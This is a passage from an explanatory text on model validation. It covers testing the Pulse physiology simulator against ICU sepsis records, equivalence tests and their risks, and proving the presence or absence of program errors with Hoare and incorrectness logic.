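In a 2026 study in the Journal of Machine Learning Research, Cornish and colleagues tried the method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body used for medical training and research. The user enters a patient's details and a condition, gives treatments, and moves the simulation forward in time. Earlier assessments of Pulse compared its outputs with values from the medical literature and with expert opinion.

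The real data came from MIMIC-III, a database of critical-care patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center from 2001 to 2012. Cornish and colleagues selected 11,677 records of adults with sepsis, identified by suspected infection and signs of organ dysfunction. They followed each patient for the first four hours in intensive care, in hourly steps. They set aside 583 records (5 per cent) for choosing hypotheses and kept 11,094 for the tests.

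The actions were hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doses are continuous but the method needs a finite list of actions, so the study sorted each treatment's doses into five bins, one for no dose and four based on the quartiles of the nonzero doses. That makes 25 possible actions an hour and 390,625 possible sequences over four hours. Doctors used the 25 actions very unevenly. Patients got neither treatment in 16,659 of the 46,708 patient-hours (36 per cent), while the two rarest combinations occurred 145 times each.

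For each quantity, such as heart rate or blood sodium, the study divided the patients at every hour into 16 groups by sex, quarter of the age range, and whether the quantity was above or below its median. It kept only the combinations of actions and groups that at least one of the 583 held-back patients had followed. It clipped the quantity to the range between its 20th and 80th percentiles among the matching held-back patients. The procedure produced 721 combinations, each with a lower and an upper bound, for a total of 1,442 hypotheses. Cornish and colleagues ran Pulse 26,115 times to test them.

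They rejected 85 of the 1,442. For comparison, they also tested Pulse with Manski's original bounds, which don't use the readings between the steps.

| Quantity | Rejections with the sequential bounds | Rejections with Manski's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Sodium in the blood | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Potassium in the blood | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |
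| Calcium in the blood | 5 of 88 | 0 of 46 |
| Glucose in the blood | 5 of 96 | 1 of 46 |
| Arterial carbon dioxide pressure | 3 of 70 | 0 of 46 |
| Bicarbonate in the blood | 2 of 90 | 1 of 46 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 2 of 154 | 0 of 46 |
| Arterial oxygen pressure | 0 of 78 | 1 of 46 |
| Diastolic pressure, mean pressure, breathing rate and heart rate | 0 of 498 | 0 of 184 |
| Total | 85 of 1,442 | 22 of 644 |

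The published totals disagree slightly in two places, but neither discrepancy affects the 85. The article's text reports rejections for ten quantities, but its tables show only nine for the sequential bounds. The tenth may be arterial oxygen, which has a rejection with Manski's bounds. The appendix also lists a fifteenth quantity, the acidity of arterial blood, with 80 further hypotheses (46 for Manski's bounds) and no rejections.

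The sequential bounds detected errors in potassium, calcium, carbon dioxide and systolic pressure that Manski's bounds missed, and did far better on chloride. However, only Manski's bounds detected an error in arterial oxygen. Part of the difference in the totals comes from testing more than twice as many hypotheses with the sequential bounds.

For every quantity with rejections, the errors went in one direction. Pulse put chloride and skin temperature too low on average, and sodium and glucose too high. A consistent bias like this is easier for a developer to trace than scattered mistakes. The number of rejections doesn't reliably indicate the size of an error, though, because it also depends on how many patients were in each group and how often doctors chose the treatments in question.

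Cornish and colleagues repeated the tests with the *bootstrap*, which estimates a margin of error by drawing new samples from the data at random, with replacement. This gave 281 rejections, compared with 85 from Hoeffding's inequality. The 85 are much safer, because the bootstrap's guarantee is only approximate and the study drew only 100 new samples for each margin. Under Holm's correction, the first rejection depends on a tail probability of about 1 in 58,000, and 100 samples are far too few to estimate it.

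The number of rejections for each quantity also stayed about the same when Cornish and colleagues made moderate changes to the floor and ceiling used for clipping. Much wider clipping ranges led to fewer rejections, as expected from the formula for the margins.

### Close matches that failed

In some of the study's cases, a direct comparison would have misled the assessor. In one, Cornish and colleagues plotted Pulse's average bicarbonate against the average among real patients who had the same treatment, for two combinations of treatment and group. The test rejected Pulse at the first hour in the combination where the averages were closer, because Pulse's average was above the upper bound. In the other combination, Pulse's average was further from the patients' but stayed within the bounds for all four hours, so Pulse may be accurate there.

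To see how this can happen, suppose an outcome is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and treated patients average 0.50 in each of two groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who got the treatment | 90% | 30% |
| Average among treated patients | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Upper bound for the whole group | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Simulator's average | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Verdict, given enough data | Incorrect | No verdict |

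The first group has too few untreated patients to explain even a modest gap. In the second group, most patients are untreated, so the simulator could be right if the treatment would have worked differently for them.

Glucose gave a similar result. The distributions of simulated and real values looked very similar for two combinations, but the test rejected Pulse for only one of them. Such plots don't show how many patients are missing because they had some other treatment.

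The test was still useful when the bounds were wide. Some rejections came from combinations that only about 30 per cent of the relevant patients had followed, where the bounds cover about 70 per cent of the range.

### What the rejections mean for Pulse

Cornish and colleagues conclude that Pulse does not simulate the rejected quantities accurately for these patients. This is a fair conclusion about Pulse as they ran it, but because of Duhem's problem, the rejections alone do not identify the cause of the inaccuracy.

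The tested version of Pulse lets users set only seven of the 17 recorded features at the start: age, sex, weight, heart rate, breathing rate, and systolic and diastolic pressure. The other ten start at default values. Of the 85 rejections, 83 concern features that start at defaults, and the other two concern systolic pressure. Pulse might therefore represent the effects of fluids and vasopressors quite well and still fail these tests because its virtual patients begin with the wrong blood chemistry. A clinician who relies on the output is misled either way, but the distinction matters to a developer because letting users enter the missing values would be a different job from correcting the physiology.

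The way the study ran Pulse could also have caused some of the errors. Each virtual patient got the median dose of its bin, whereas the real patients in the top fluid bin got anything above 214 millilitres an hour. The virtual patients also ate and drank at the third hour, which might have raised their glucose, but this can't explain the bicarbonate error, which appeared after one hour.

The method required binning the doses. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) may offer a way around this, since it gives bounds for continuous doses. These bounds assume smoothness, which roughly means that neither a patient's response nor the chance of getting a particular dose changes abruptly as the dose changes.

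Patient selection is another weak point. The study excluded anyone missing an hourly reading in the first four hours. If some readings were missing because of how patients responded to treatment, the remaining patients do not represent everyone who arrived, and a simulator that is accurate for all arrivals could fail the test.

Users have no more reason than before to trust the quantities without rejections. The tests rejected none of the 334 hypotheses about heart rate and breathing rate, but Pulse started each run with the patient's own values for both, and the tests had little power to detect small errors. The rejection counts also don't show whether the errors the study found are large enough to matter. Cornish and colleagues suggest replacing the one-sided margins with two-sided ones, which may show more precisely where a simulator's average lies relative to the bounds.

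### Limits of the method

Like the results of a trial, the records show only how patients responded at the time, and the latest MIMIC-III records are from 2012. If patients in the same recorded condition now respond differently, perhaps because hospitals have changed the rest of their care, a simulator could be right about today's patients and fail on the old data, or the reverse. The worst-case bounds allow for what the doctors knew but did not write down, not for changes over time.

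Cornish and colleagues call their choice of patient groups ad hoc. A serious error confined to, say, patients with kidney disease could go undetected in groups based only on sex, age and one reading. They suggest automating the search, perhaps with machine learning, and focusing on regions where earlier tests found signs of error. The guarantee depends on choosing each hypothesis without looking at the records that test it, so the assessor would have to be careful about which data guided the search. Smaller groups also have wider margins.

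The tests also concern predictions made at the start, before anyone has acted, whereas many digital twins update their predictions as new readings arrive. For these twins, "correct" can have two meanings. Suppose a car brakes gently at first, and the twin has to predict the chance that hard braking would now stop it. If an automatic system starts every car with gentle braking, the gentle start is no evidence about the condition of the pads, and the chance for the fleet is still 66 per cent. But if a driver chose to brake gently, the car almost certainly has old pads, and the chance is 10 per cent.

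A twin that is correct for the automatic system would therefore be wrong when used to advise human drivers. Cornish and colleagues note that their method can also test a twin used this way, if the assessor treats everything recorded so far, including the driver's choices, as the starting state and tests the predictions from there.

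## Significance tests and equivalence tests

The tests on Pulse showed that some averages were wrong, but not whether the errors were large enough to matter. Many statistical comparisons of models with data have the same limitation, which comes from the assessor's choice of hypothesis. A significance test starts from a *null hypothesis* and rejects it only if the data would be very surprising if it were true. Failing to reject the null doesn't establish it, so if the null is that the model is right, the test can only falsify the model. To verify the model, the assessor needs to start from the null that the model is wrong.

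### When the null is that the model is right

Suppose an assessor compares the real waits of n patients at the clinic with the waits the simulator predicted for them. She calculates the difference for each patient (real minus simulated) and treats the differences as independent. Let Δ be the average difference over all the patients the clinic might see. In the usual test, the null hypothesis is that Δ is zero. She divides the mean difference in her sample by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n. She rejects the null if the result, t, is above about 2 or below about −2.

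If the simulator is correct, Δ is zero, so a rejection refutes the simulator with a 5 per cent risk of error. A failure to reject doesn't show that the simulator is correct, but modellers have commonly treated it as a pass. Robinson and Froese (2004), in *Model validation using equivalence tests*, object that a test is then more likely to validate a model if it has low power, meaning a small chance of detecting an error that is there. Suppose the clinic can tolerate an average error of one minute, the simulator is off by two, and the differences have a known standard deviation of four minutes. A test on 16 patients would miss the error 48 per cent of the time and a test on four would miss it 83 per cent of the time, so collecting less data makes the simulator more likely to pass.

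Foresters face this risk when they estimate a tree's biomass from simple measurements, because checking an estimate takes a lot of work. A study listed in DPIRD's *Natural Resources Research Articles*, a Western Australian government catalogue, found that samples of 15 trees or fewer had too little power to prevent a wrong "validation" 37 to 46 per cent of the time. It recommends sampling at least 50 trees of each species.

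Abundant data cause the opposite problem, as they did for the die simulator that was good enough for the game designer. If the clinic's simulator is off by three seconds on average, the error won't matter to the clinic, but a test on 100,000 patients would reject the simulator 98 per cent of the time.

Sargent deals with the second problem by testing a range. His null hypothesis is that the model is valid within its acceptable range of accuracy, so an error of three seconds no longer counts against it. But validity is still the null hypothesis, so a small sample will still usually fail to reject a bad model. He therefore asks the assessor to work out how likely the test is to accept an invalid model, rather than rely only on the lack of a rejection.

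### When the null is that the model is wrong

Robinson and Froese recommend *equivalence tests*, which put the burden of proof on the model. The assessor chooses a margin, δ, and her null hypothesis is that the average error is at least that large in one direction or the other:

> Null hypothesis: Δ ≤ −δ or Δ ≥ δ

If she rejects the null, she concludes that the average error is smaller than δ. Regulators have long needed such tests. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* gives two examples: showing that a new drug has the same effect as the standard one, and showing that a native plant has recovered its former density.

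An equivalence test shows that a simulator is adequate by falsifying the claim that it is inadequate. If the simulator's average error were δ or more, the mean difference in the sample would rarely be very close to zero. If the mean difference is that close, the assessor rejects the claim by modus tollens, with a small risk of error. Since the average error must be either within the margin δ or outside it, rejecting the claim that it is outside establishes that it is within. This is a verification because an average error within the margin guarantees that the simulator is correct, in the looser sense, for average waits.

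An equivalence test cannot verify exact agreement. If δ were zero, the null hypothesis would include every possible value of Δ, so no data could refute it.

| Null hypothesis | What a rejection establishes | Likely result with very few data | Likely result with abundant data and a tiny error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average error is zero | The model is not exactly right | No rejection, even of a bad model | Rejection of a useful model |
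| The average error is within the margin | The model is inadequate | No rejection, even of a bad model | No rejection |
| The average error is at or beyond the margin | The model is adequate | No certificate, even for a good model | A certificate |

### Two one-sided tests

The standard method, due to the statistician Schuirmann, splits the null hypothesis in two.

1. The assessor chooses δ and the error rate, usually 5 per cent, before she looks at the data.
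2. She calculates the mean difference, d, and its standard error, SE.
3. She tests whether Δ could be as low as −δ, by calculating (d + δ)/SE.
4. She tests whether Δ could be as high as δ, by calculating (δ − d)/SE.
5. She accepts the simulator only if both results exceed the one-sided critical value, which is about 1.65 in large samples.

She runs two tests but does not need the stricter threshold that Holm's method would require. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that at most one of the two hypotheses can be true, since Δ can't be both below −δ and above δ. So she has at most one chance to reject a true hypothesis.

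A quicker way to get the same answer is to compute the 90 per cent confidence interval for Δ. The simulator passes at the 5 per cent level exactly when this interval lies entirely between −δ and δ. The interval covers 90 per cent because each of the two tests leaves out 5 per cent at one end. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends reporting the interval with the margin, so that readers can see how much the verdict depends on the choice of δ.

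Suppose the clinic's margin is one minute, and the sample has a mean difference of 0.4 minutes and a standard deviation of 4 minutes. The verdicts depend on how many patients produced those figures:

| | 100 patients | 400 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Usual test of zero difference: t | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Verdict of the usual test | None | Incorrect |
| Test against −1: (0.4 + 1)/SE | 3.5 | 7.0 |
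| Test against +1: (1 − 0.4)/SE | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 90 per cent interval for Δ | −0.26 to 1.06 | 0.07 to 0.73 |
| Verdict of the equivalence test | None | Adequate |

With 100 patients, neither test is conclusive, because the average error might be zero or slightly more than a minute. With 400 patients, the usual test rejects the simulator and the equivalence test accepts it. These results are compatible, because the first means that the average error is not zero and the second means that it is less than a minute, which is what the clinic needs to know.

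Some modellers require a model to pass both tests. *Incorporating buccal mass planar mechanics and anatomical features improves neuromechanical modeling*, which compares a model of feeding in the sea slug *Aplysia* with animal data, says that predictions should be both equivalent to the data and not significantly different from them. The problem with this rule is that a larger sample can make a simulator fail. In the clinic example, with 200 patients and the same mean and standard deviation, t is 1.4 and the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.87, so the simulator passes both tests. With 400 patients it fails the significance test, even though the evidence that its error is tolerable is stronger.

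A second test is better used to look for inadequacy. If the whole 90 per cent interval lies outside the margin, as it would with 100 patients and a mean difference of two minutes (1.34 to 2.66), the assessor can declare the simulator inadequate. If the interval crosses the edge of the margin, she withholds judgement. She can then reach any of the three verdicts from one interval, and each kind of wrong verdict has a probability of about 5 per cent at most if the margin is a few standard errors wide.

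### The builder's risk and the user's risk

Balci and Sargent introduced the terms "model builder's risk" (of rejecting a valid model) and "model user's risk" (of accepting an invalid one) in 1981. In a test whose null is that the model is valid, the error rate that the assessor sets in advance caps the builder's risk, and the user's risk depends on the amount of data. An equivalence test swaps the two. The assessor caps the user's risk, and the builder bears the cost of a small sample. (A builder whose model misses a certificate for lack of data has received no verdict, but if the users will only adopt a certified model, the effect is the same.)

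For the clinic, with a margin of one minute and a user's risk of 5 per cent, the chance that an equivalence test accepts the simulator is roughly:

| True average error | 100 patients | 400 patients | 1,600 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 0.4 minutes | 41% | 91% | Over 99% |
| 0.8 minutes | 12% | 26% | 64% |
| 1 minute (just inadequate) | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With 100 patients, even a simulator with no average error fails the test 39 per cent of the time. With fewer than about 45, it can't pass, because the interval would extend beyond the margin even if the sample mean difference were zero. Collecting more data lowers the builder's risk without raising the user's. For a simulator with no average error, about 208 patients would reduce the builder's risk to 5 per cent. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of patients needed.

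With a fixed amount of data, lowering one risk raises the other. With 100 patients and a true error of 0.4 minutes, the builder's risk is 59 per cent. Raising the allowed user's risk from 5 to 20 per cent would cut the builder's risk to about 26 per cent. Widening the margin to two minutes instead would cut it to about 1 per cent and leave the stated user's risk at 5 per cent. However, a simulator that is off by 1.5 minutes would then pass 35 per cent of the time, up from about 0.2 per cent under the old margin. The stated user's risk does not reflect this increase because the simulator no longer counts as invalid under the wider margin.

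The number of outputs tested also affects the risks. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) tests AI agents that build simulators of factories, and compares each simulator with a reference model. Throughput and the share of time that machines are busy must agree to within 5 per cent, and waiting times and the average number of items at each point to within 15 per cent. A simulator counts as valid only if every output passes. This rule does not raise the user's risk, because a simulator with one bad output can pass only if the test of that output goes wrong. It can raise the builder's risk a great deal. If ten outputs each had an independent 95 per cent chance of passing, a good simulator would pass on all ten only 60 per cent of the time. The paper therefore calibrates the criterion so that a correct simulator passes with a probability of at least 95 per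 cent. Both risks could be kept low because the data came from 100 runs of each program, and extra runs take only computer time. However, the comparison is with another model, so a pass can't show that either resembles a real factory.

Extra simulation runs cannot replace real data. *Matrix Approach Assessment of Cabotegravir Drug–Drug Interactions with OAT1/OAT3 Substrates* compares simulated drug trials with published results and requires the simulated average to lie within a factor of 1.3 of the published one. It puts a confidence interval around only the simulated average. Simulating more trials could make this interval arbitrarily narrow, but it would not reduce the error in the published average. A test that limits the user's risk has to account for the errors in both averages.

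### A test on a forest model

Robinson and Froese demonstrated their proposal on an empirical model of forest growth, which they compared with an extensive database of field measurements. Robinson (2025) notes in *Package {equivalence}*, the manual for his software, that the article's printed formula for one version of the test omits a square root. Anyone who applied the printed formula to 400 patients with a margin of a quarter of a standard deviation (one minute in the clinic example) would accept mean differences of up to about 2.2 minutes, when the correct limit is about 0.67 minutes.

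Other foresters have since used the method on large samples. In *Analyzing the impacts of forest disturbance on individual tree diameter increment*, Glasby, Russell and Domke (2019) tested equations that US forest managers use to predict how much a tree's trunk will thicken in ten years. Surveyors had measured the same trees about every five years on permanent plots in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin. Glasby and colleagues scaled the observed growth to ten years and subtracted the predicted growth. They set the margin at 20 per cent of the standard deviation of these differences.

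On undisturbed plots, the equations overpredicted growth by an average of 0.08 centimetres per decade, with a standard deviation of 1.98. The margin was therefore about 0.40 centimetres, and the equations passed. On plots disturbed by fire, storms, insects or other causes, they underpredicted growth by an average of 0.30 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 2.24, and Glasby and colleagues report that they failed. That result seems inconsistent with the published figures, because for 7,036 trees the 90 per cent interval should run from about 0.26 to 0.34 centimetres, well within a margin of 0.45.

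The equations failed on plots damaged by animals because the average error itself, 0.81 centimetres with a standard deviation of 2.64, was outside the margin of 0.53.

When Glasby and colleagues tested each species separately, the equations rarely passed the equivalence test. Some of these failures were probably due more to small samples than to poor fit. For jack pine, the equations passed on undisturbed plots with an average error of 0.15 centimetres but failed on disturbed plots, where the average error was only 0.10 centimetres and the standard deviation was the same. With those figures, a sample needs about 135 trees to pass. A manager who treats every failure as proof of a bad equation is therefore committing the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

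### When a prediction of no effect also passes

A wide margin can let a simulator pass an equivalence test without predicting anything useful. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) examines this problem in simulations of survey experiments. In these experiments, researchers show some people a message and others a different one or none, then compare the groups' average answers. Some researchers now ask a large language model, a program that generates text, to predict the result or to answer in place of the people. They then test whether the simulated effect is equivalent to the real one.

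Shao and colleagues compare the language model with a baseline that always predicts an effect of exactly zero. This baseline passes whenever the 90 per cent interval for the real effect lies within the margin, so an assessor can tell whether it will pass before anyone runs a simulation. If the baseline will pass, a pass for the language model does not show that the model responds to the message at all.

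They applied the check to an archive of 70 experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had predicted 156 differences between groups. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed on 58 of them, and a constant prediction of zero also passed on 42 of those 58. A simulator that did not respond to the messages but had the same random noise as GPT-4 would have passed on about 61. The number of passes was therefore no evidence that GPT-4 had predicted anything.

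The better evidence came from the differences on which the prediction of zero failed. GPT-4 passed on 16 of these, and a simulator with no response would have passed on only about 1.6. GPT-4's predictions also had a correlation of 0.81 with the observed effects. So GPT-4 did predict something about how people respond, but the plain pass count did not reveal it. (Shao and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, since they added it after seeing results from another part of their study.)

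The other part of the study used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate two experiments that told people how common certain views about climate change were. The simulation passed three of four tests on what people intended to do, but a prediction of no change would have passed all four. On an index of what people believed about others' views, the simulated change was 0.065 standard deviations and the real change was 0.351.

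Shao and colleagues recommend reporting, with every equivalence result, the smallest margin at which a prediction of zero would have passed. This checks how severe the test was for one flaw, a lack of any response.

A narrower margin would help only if the human data were precise enough. At a margin of 0.10 standard deviations, the human results for 63 per cent of the 156 differences were too uncertain for any independent prediction to pass, however accurate. An experiment with two equal groups needs about 540 people in each group for any simulation to be able to pass at that margin, and about 136 at a margin of 0.20.

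### Who should set the margin

δ depends on how much error the users can tolerate, so it can't be derived from the statistics. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* advises researchers to consider the smallest effect that would matter to them. For the clinic, δ might follow from a decision the manager has to make. If she has promised an average wait of at most 20 minutes, and the simulator predicts 18.5 minutes under a new rota, an average error of less than 1.5 minutes would not change her choice. If the simulator predicted 19.8 minutes, δ would need to be much smaller.

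According to Sargent, a model's developers, its users, or a third party independent of both can decide whether it is valid. He considers the developers the worst choice, and the argument against letting them set the margin is at least as strong. Developers gain from a wide margin and users suffer from it, so the users, or someone who answers to them, should set it. Affected people who are not users, such as the neighbours of a waste repository, also have a claim to be consulted.

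Modellers often avoid the question by expressing the margin in standard deviations. Robinson's manual gives the statistician Stefan Wellek's rule of thumb that 0.25 standard deviations makes a strict test and 0.5 a liberal one. Such a margin is wider for a worse simulator. If the clinic's simulator became more erratic and the standard deviation of its errors doubled to eight minutes, the "strict" margin would grow from one minute to two. Glasby and colleagues had a practical reason to be strict, since a 10 per cent error in tree diameters can become a 25 per cent error in the total cross-section of the trunks in a stand. But that is a reason to set the limit in centimetres or per cent rather than as a fraction of the standard deviation.

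*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) proposes setting the margin to the smallest difference that the test could detect with a chosen power. This is convenient for the analyst, but it means that a smaller sample gives a wider margin, even though the harm to a patient who waits too long does not depend on the sample size.

With 100 patients the interval ended at 1.06 minutes, so an assessor who chose the margin afterwards could abuse the test by setting it at 1.1 to make the simulator pass. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) studies methods for margins not fixed in advance. A simpler safeguard is to report the smallest margin that would have passed, as Glasby and colleagues did for their equations. In the clinic example it is 1.06 minutes with 100 patients and 0.73 with 400. These figures are upper limits on the average error, with 95 per cent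 confidence, and users can compare them with the error they can tolerate.

### What the certificate covers

The clinic's certificate covers only the average wait. If the differences between individual predicted and actual waits are normally distributed with a mean of 0.4 minutes and a standard deviation of 4 minutes, about 80 per cent of the predictions are wrong by more than a minute. These errors may not matter to a manager planning a rota, but they matter to a patient who wants to know whether there is time to fetch a coffee.

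Assessors can test more than the average. *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation* fits a straight line to the observations as a function of the predictions, then tests whether the predictions are right on average and whether the line's slope is close enough to 1. A slope well below 1 would mean that the simulator's long waits are too long and its short waits too short. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* compares whole distributions, which would reveal a simulator with the right average but too few very long waits. One of its tests can exceed its stated error rate, especially when the margin is small. A safer version has less power.

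Even for averages, validating a model on one output does not validate it on another. *A validation and evaluation of the Prognosis individual-tree basal area increment model* (2007) estimates that a widely used forest model overpredicts diameter growth by 14 per cent but volume growth by only 2 per cent. A timber buyer interested in volume and an ecologist interested in diameter could reasonably disagree about whether to use it.

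Passing an equivalence test also supports the simulator only for the mix of conditions in the sample. Suppose half of the clinic's patients come in the morning and wait two minutes longer than the simulator predicts, and half come in the afternoon and wait two minutes less. The average difference is zero, so with 400 patients the simulator would almost certainly pass, although it is off by twice the margin all day. If the manager moved most appointments to the morning, the average error would grow toward two minutes. Sargent's procedure would expose the problem because it tests each set of conditions separately, but each test needs enough data of its own.

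Sargent admits that assessors often can't meet the requirements of such tests. The data may not be independent or normally distributed, or there may be too few to give a usefully narrow confidence interval. So modellers most often compare graphs of the real and simulated outputs and judge the match subjectively. A graph can reveal a difference between mornings and afternoons that a single average hides. But this kind of comparison has no stated user's risk, and people can easily disagree about whether two curves are close enough unless someone has written down a margin first.

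## Proving the absence or the presence of program errors

An assessor can't be certain that the clinic's simulator will be right about the next patient, however many she has tested it on. She can be more certain about whether the program follows its design. A programming language defines what every instruction does, so a program is a closed system, unlike an aquifer, which outside events can always affect. People can therefore prove claims about everything a program could ever do, but such a proof is only code verification and does not show that the design fits the world.

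Ordinary testing rarely proves that a program has no errors. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1976 that testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". *Program analysis*, lecture slides by Bruni and Gori (2024), reproduces an article by Peter O'Hearn that quotes this remark. Dijkstra was arguing for proofs of correctness, and Tony Hoare had published a logic for writing them in 1969. In 2020 O'Hearn published a counterpart for proving that a program contains an error.

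### Two kinds of triple

Take a program that starts with an integer x from −2 to 2 and sets y to x·x. A *state* gives a value to every variable. This program can finish in five states:

| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Statements in both logics have three parts: a condition P on the starting state, a program c, and a condition Q on the final state. The logics differ in how Q relates to the reachable final states, which are the states c can finish in when it starts in a state that satisfies P.

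A Hoare triple, {P} c {Q}, holds when every final state that program c can reach from a state satisfying P satisfies Q. An incorrectness triple, [P] c [Q], holds when every state satisfying Q is a final state that c can reach from some state satisfying P.

In a true Hoare triple, Q is an over-approximation. It includes every final state that can occur, and perhaps some that cannot. For example, this triple is true, although y can never be 3:

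> {−2 ≤ x ≤ 2} y := x·x {0 ≤ y ≤ 4}

In a true incorrectness triple, Q is an under-approximation. It includes only final states that can occur, and perhaps not all of them. This one is true, although it leaves out four of the five:

> [−2 ≤ x ≤ 2] y := x·x [x = 2 and y = 4]

It would be false if Q were just "y = 4", because the state with x = 0 and y = 4 satisfies that condition but the program can't reach it. Verbeek, Sefat and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem in *On Extending Incorrectness Logic with Backwards Reasoning* and extend the logic so that users can declare x irrelevant and ask only about y.

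Suppose that some final states count as errors. If an over-approximation contains no error, the program can't end in one. If an under-approximation contains an error, the program really can. The other two combinations decide nothing:

| | Q contains an error | Q contains no error |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | No verdict (it may be a false alarm) | The program has no error |
| Under-approximation | The program has an error | No verdict (it may have missed one) |

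(A Hoare triple does not cover runs that never finish, so a program that loops forever satisfies every Hoare triple.)

### Why the rules run in opposite directions

Each logic has a *rule of consequence*, which derives new triples from old ones. In Hoare's logic, the prover may shrink the set of starting states and enlarge the set of final states. For example, she can infer from the Hoare triple above that if x is 1, then y will be at least 0. The rule is sound because removing starting states can't make new final states reachable, and a set that contains all the reachable final states still contains them after it is enlarged.

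In incorrectness logic, the prover may enlarge the set of starting states and shrink the set of final states. If the program can end with either x = 2 or x = −2, she may drop x = −2 from the final states. She may also allow x to start at any integer, because extra starting states don't make a reachable state unreachable.

As a result, the two kinds of proof allow different shortcuts, which Bruni and Gori illustrate with a slide of O'Hearn's. A proof of correctness must cover every path through the program but can leave out details along each one, while a proof of incorrectness must keep the details along a path but can omit other paths entirely.

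This can save a lot of work when a program has a loop. Verbeek and colleagues give the example of a program that adds 1 to x while x is below 10. To prove with Hoare's logic that x never ends above 10 if it starts at 10 or less, the prover has to find an *invariant*, a condition that each pass through the loop preserves. The invariant "x is at most 10" works here, but finding one for a complicated loop can be very difficult. With incorrectness logic, the prover can show that x can end at 10 by starting it at 5 and following five passes through the loop.

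An incorrectness triple can also refute a Hoare triple, which O'Hearn calls the principle of denial. For example, the triple that ends with x = 2 and y = 4 refutes, by modus tollens, the claim that y always stays below 4.

### A false alarm and a real error

Programmers seldom write such proofs by hand. Many tools instead use *abstract interpretation*, a method developed by Patrick and Radhia Cousot, to compute over-approximations automatically. A simple version, interval analysis, records only the lowest and highest values each variable might have.

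For the squaring program, the analysis starts with x between −2 and 2. It multiplies two intervals by taking the lowest and highest products of their endpoints, which here are −2 × 2 = −4 and 2 × 2 = 4, so it concludes that y is between −4 and 4. The result includes negative values because the analysis treats the two factors as separate numbers, although both are x.

Suppose the specification contains the true claim that y is never 3 and the false claim that y is never 4.

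| Method | "y is never 3" | "y is never 4" |
|---|---|---|
| Interval analysis | Warning (a false alarm) | Warning (a real error) |
| One run, with x = 2 | No verdict | Refuted |
| Runs with all five inputs | Proved | Refuted |

The analysis gives the same warning for 3 and 4 because both are in the interval. A programmer who takes every warning as proof of an error denies the antecedent. The analysis could still prove that y is never 5. The run with x = 2 refutes the second claim but provides no evidence for or against the first. Trying all five inputs settles both claims, and such exhaustive testing is the exception to Dijkstra's remark.

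Splitting the inputs into cases makes the analysis more precise. If x is −2 or −1, the interval for y is 1 to 4. If x is 0, y is 0, and if x is 1 or 2, the interval is again 1 to 4. Together the cases give 0 to 4, which removes the negative values but not the false alarm about 3.

Baldan, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation*, turn this kind of analysis into a logic in which splitting into cases is a step in a proof. In their example, a loop squares the numbers from −4 to 4, and the standard interval analysis puts the squares between −16 and 16, although none of them is negative. They also show that splitting can lead to false conclusions. An analyser that can describe a number as "negative" or "positive", but not as "any number except 0", would find that negative numbers have positive squares and that positive numbers do too. The narrowest description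 that covers both cases is "any integer", so the analyser might conclude that every integer has a positive square, which is false for 0. Baldan and colleagues therefore allow a split only if recombining the cases adds nothing that the separate cases missed.

### Why no tool can always be right

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for any non-trivial property of program behaviour, no tool can halt on every program and correctly report whether the program has that property. Behaviour here means what a program does with its inputs, not how its text is written. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

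The proof relies on an earlier result of Alan Turing's, that no algorithm can determine for every program and input whether the program will eventually halt. If such an algorithm existed, someone could use it to write a program, Contrary, that reads the text of any program and determines whether that program would halt when given its own text as input. Contrary then loops forever if the program would halt, and halts if it wouldn't. When given its own text, Contrary would halt exactly when it doesn't halt, which is a contradiction, so the algorithm can't exist.

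Next, suppose an algorithm could determine whether any given program ever outputs 4. To find out whether a program M halts on some input, we could write a new program that runs M on that input, discards M's output, and then outputs 4. The new program outputs 4 exactly when M halts, so the algorithm would solve Turing's problem. Rice's argument extends this to every other non-trivial property.

A tool can be both sound and complete if it handles only certain programs:

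- If a program has finitely many possible states, the tool can go through them all. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle this covers every real program, but the numbers quickly become too large. If x could be any 64-bit integer, there would be about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ inputs, and checking a billion of them a second would take 585 years.
- If a program has no loops and only adds and compares integers, an algorithm can settle any claim written in the same terms, even if the integers have no size limit. Allowing variables to be multiplied together breaks this, because no algorithm can determine for every polynomial whether some choice of integers makes it zero.

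We could also drop the requirement that the tool always halts. A tool that runs a program on every input in turn, for more and more steps, will eventually find any wrong output and never raise a false alarm. But if the program is correct, the search may go on forever, and the user can't tell whether running it longer would reveal an error.

### Two meanings of "sound"

In the University of Washington's slides, a tool is sound if it misses no errors, but people who build bug finders call a tool sound if it reports no false errors. *Non-Termination Proving* (Vanegue, Villard and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in the second sense, where "soundness" rules out false claims that a program runs forever. A bug finder that is sound in this sense may still miss hundreds of errors.

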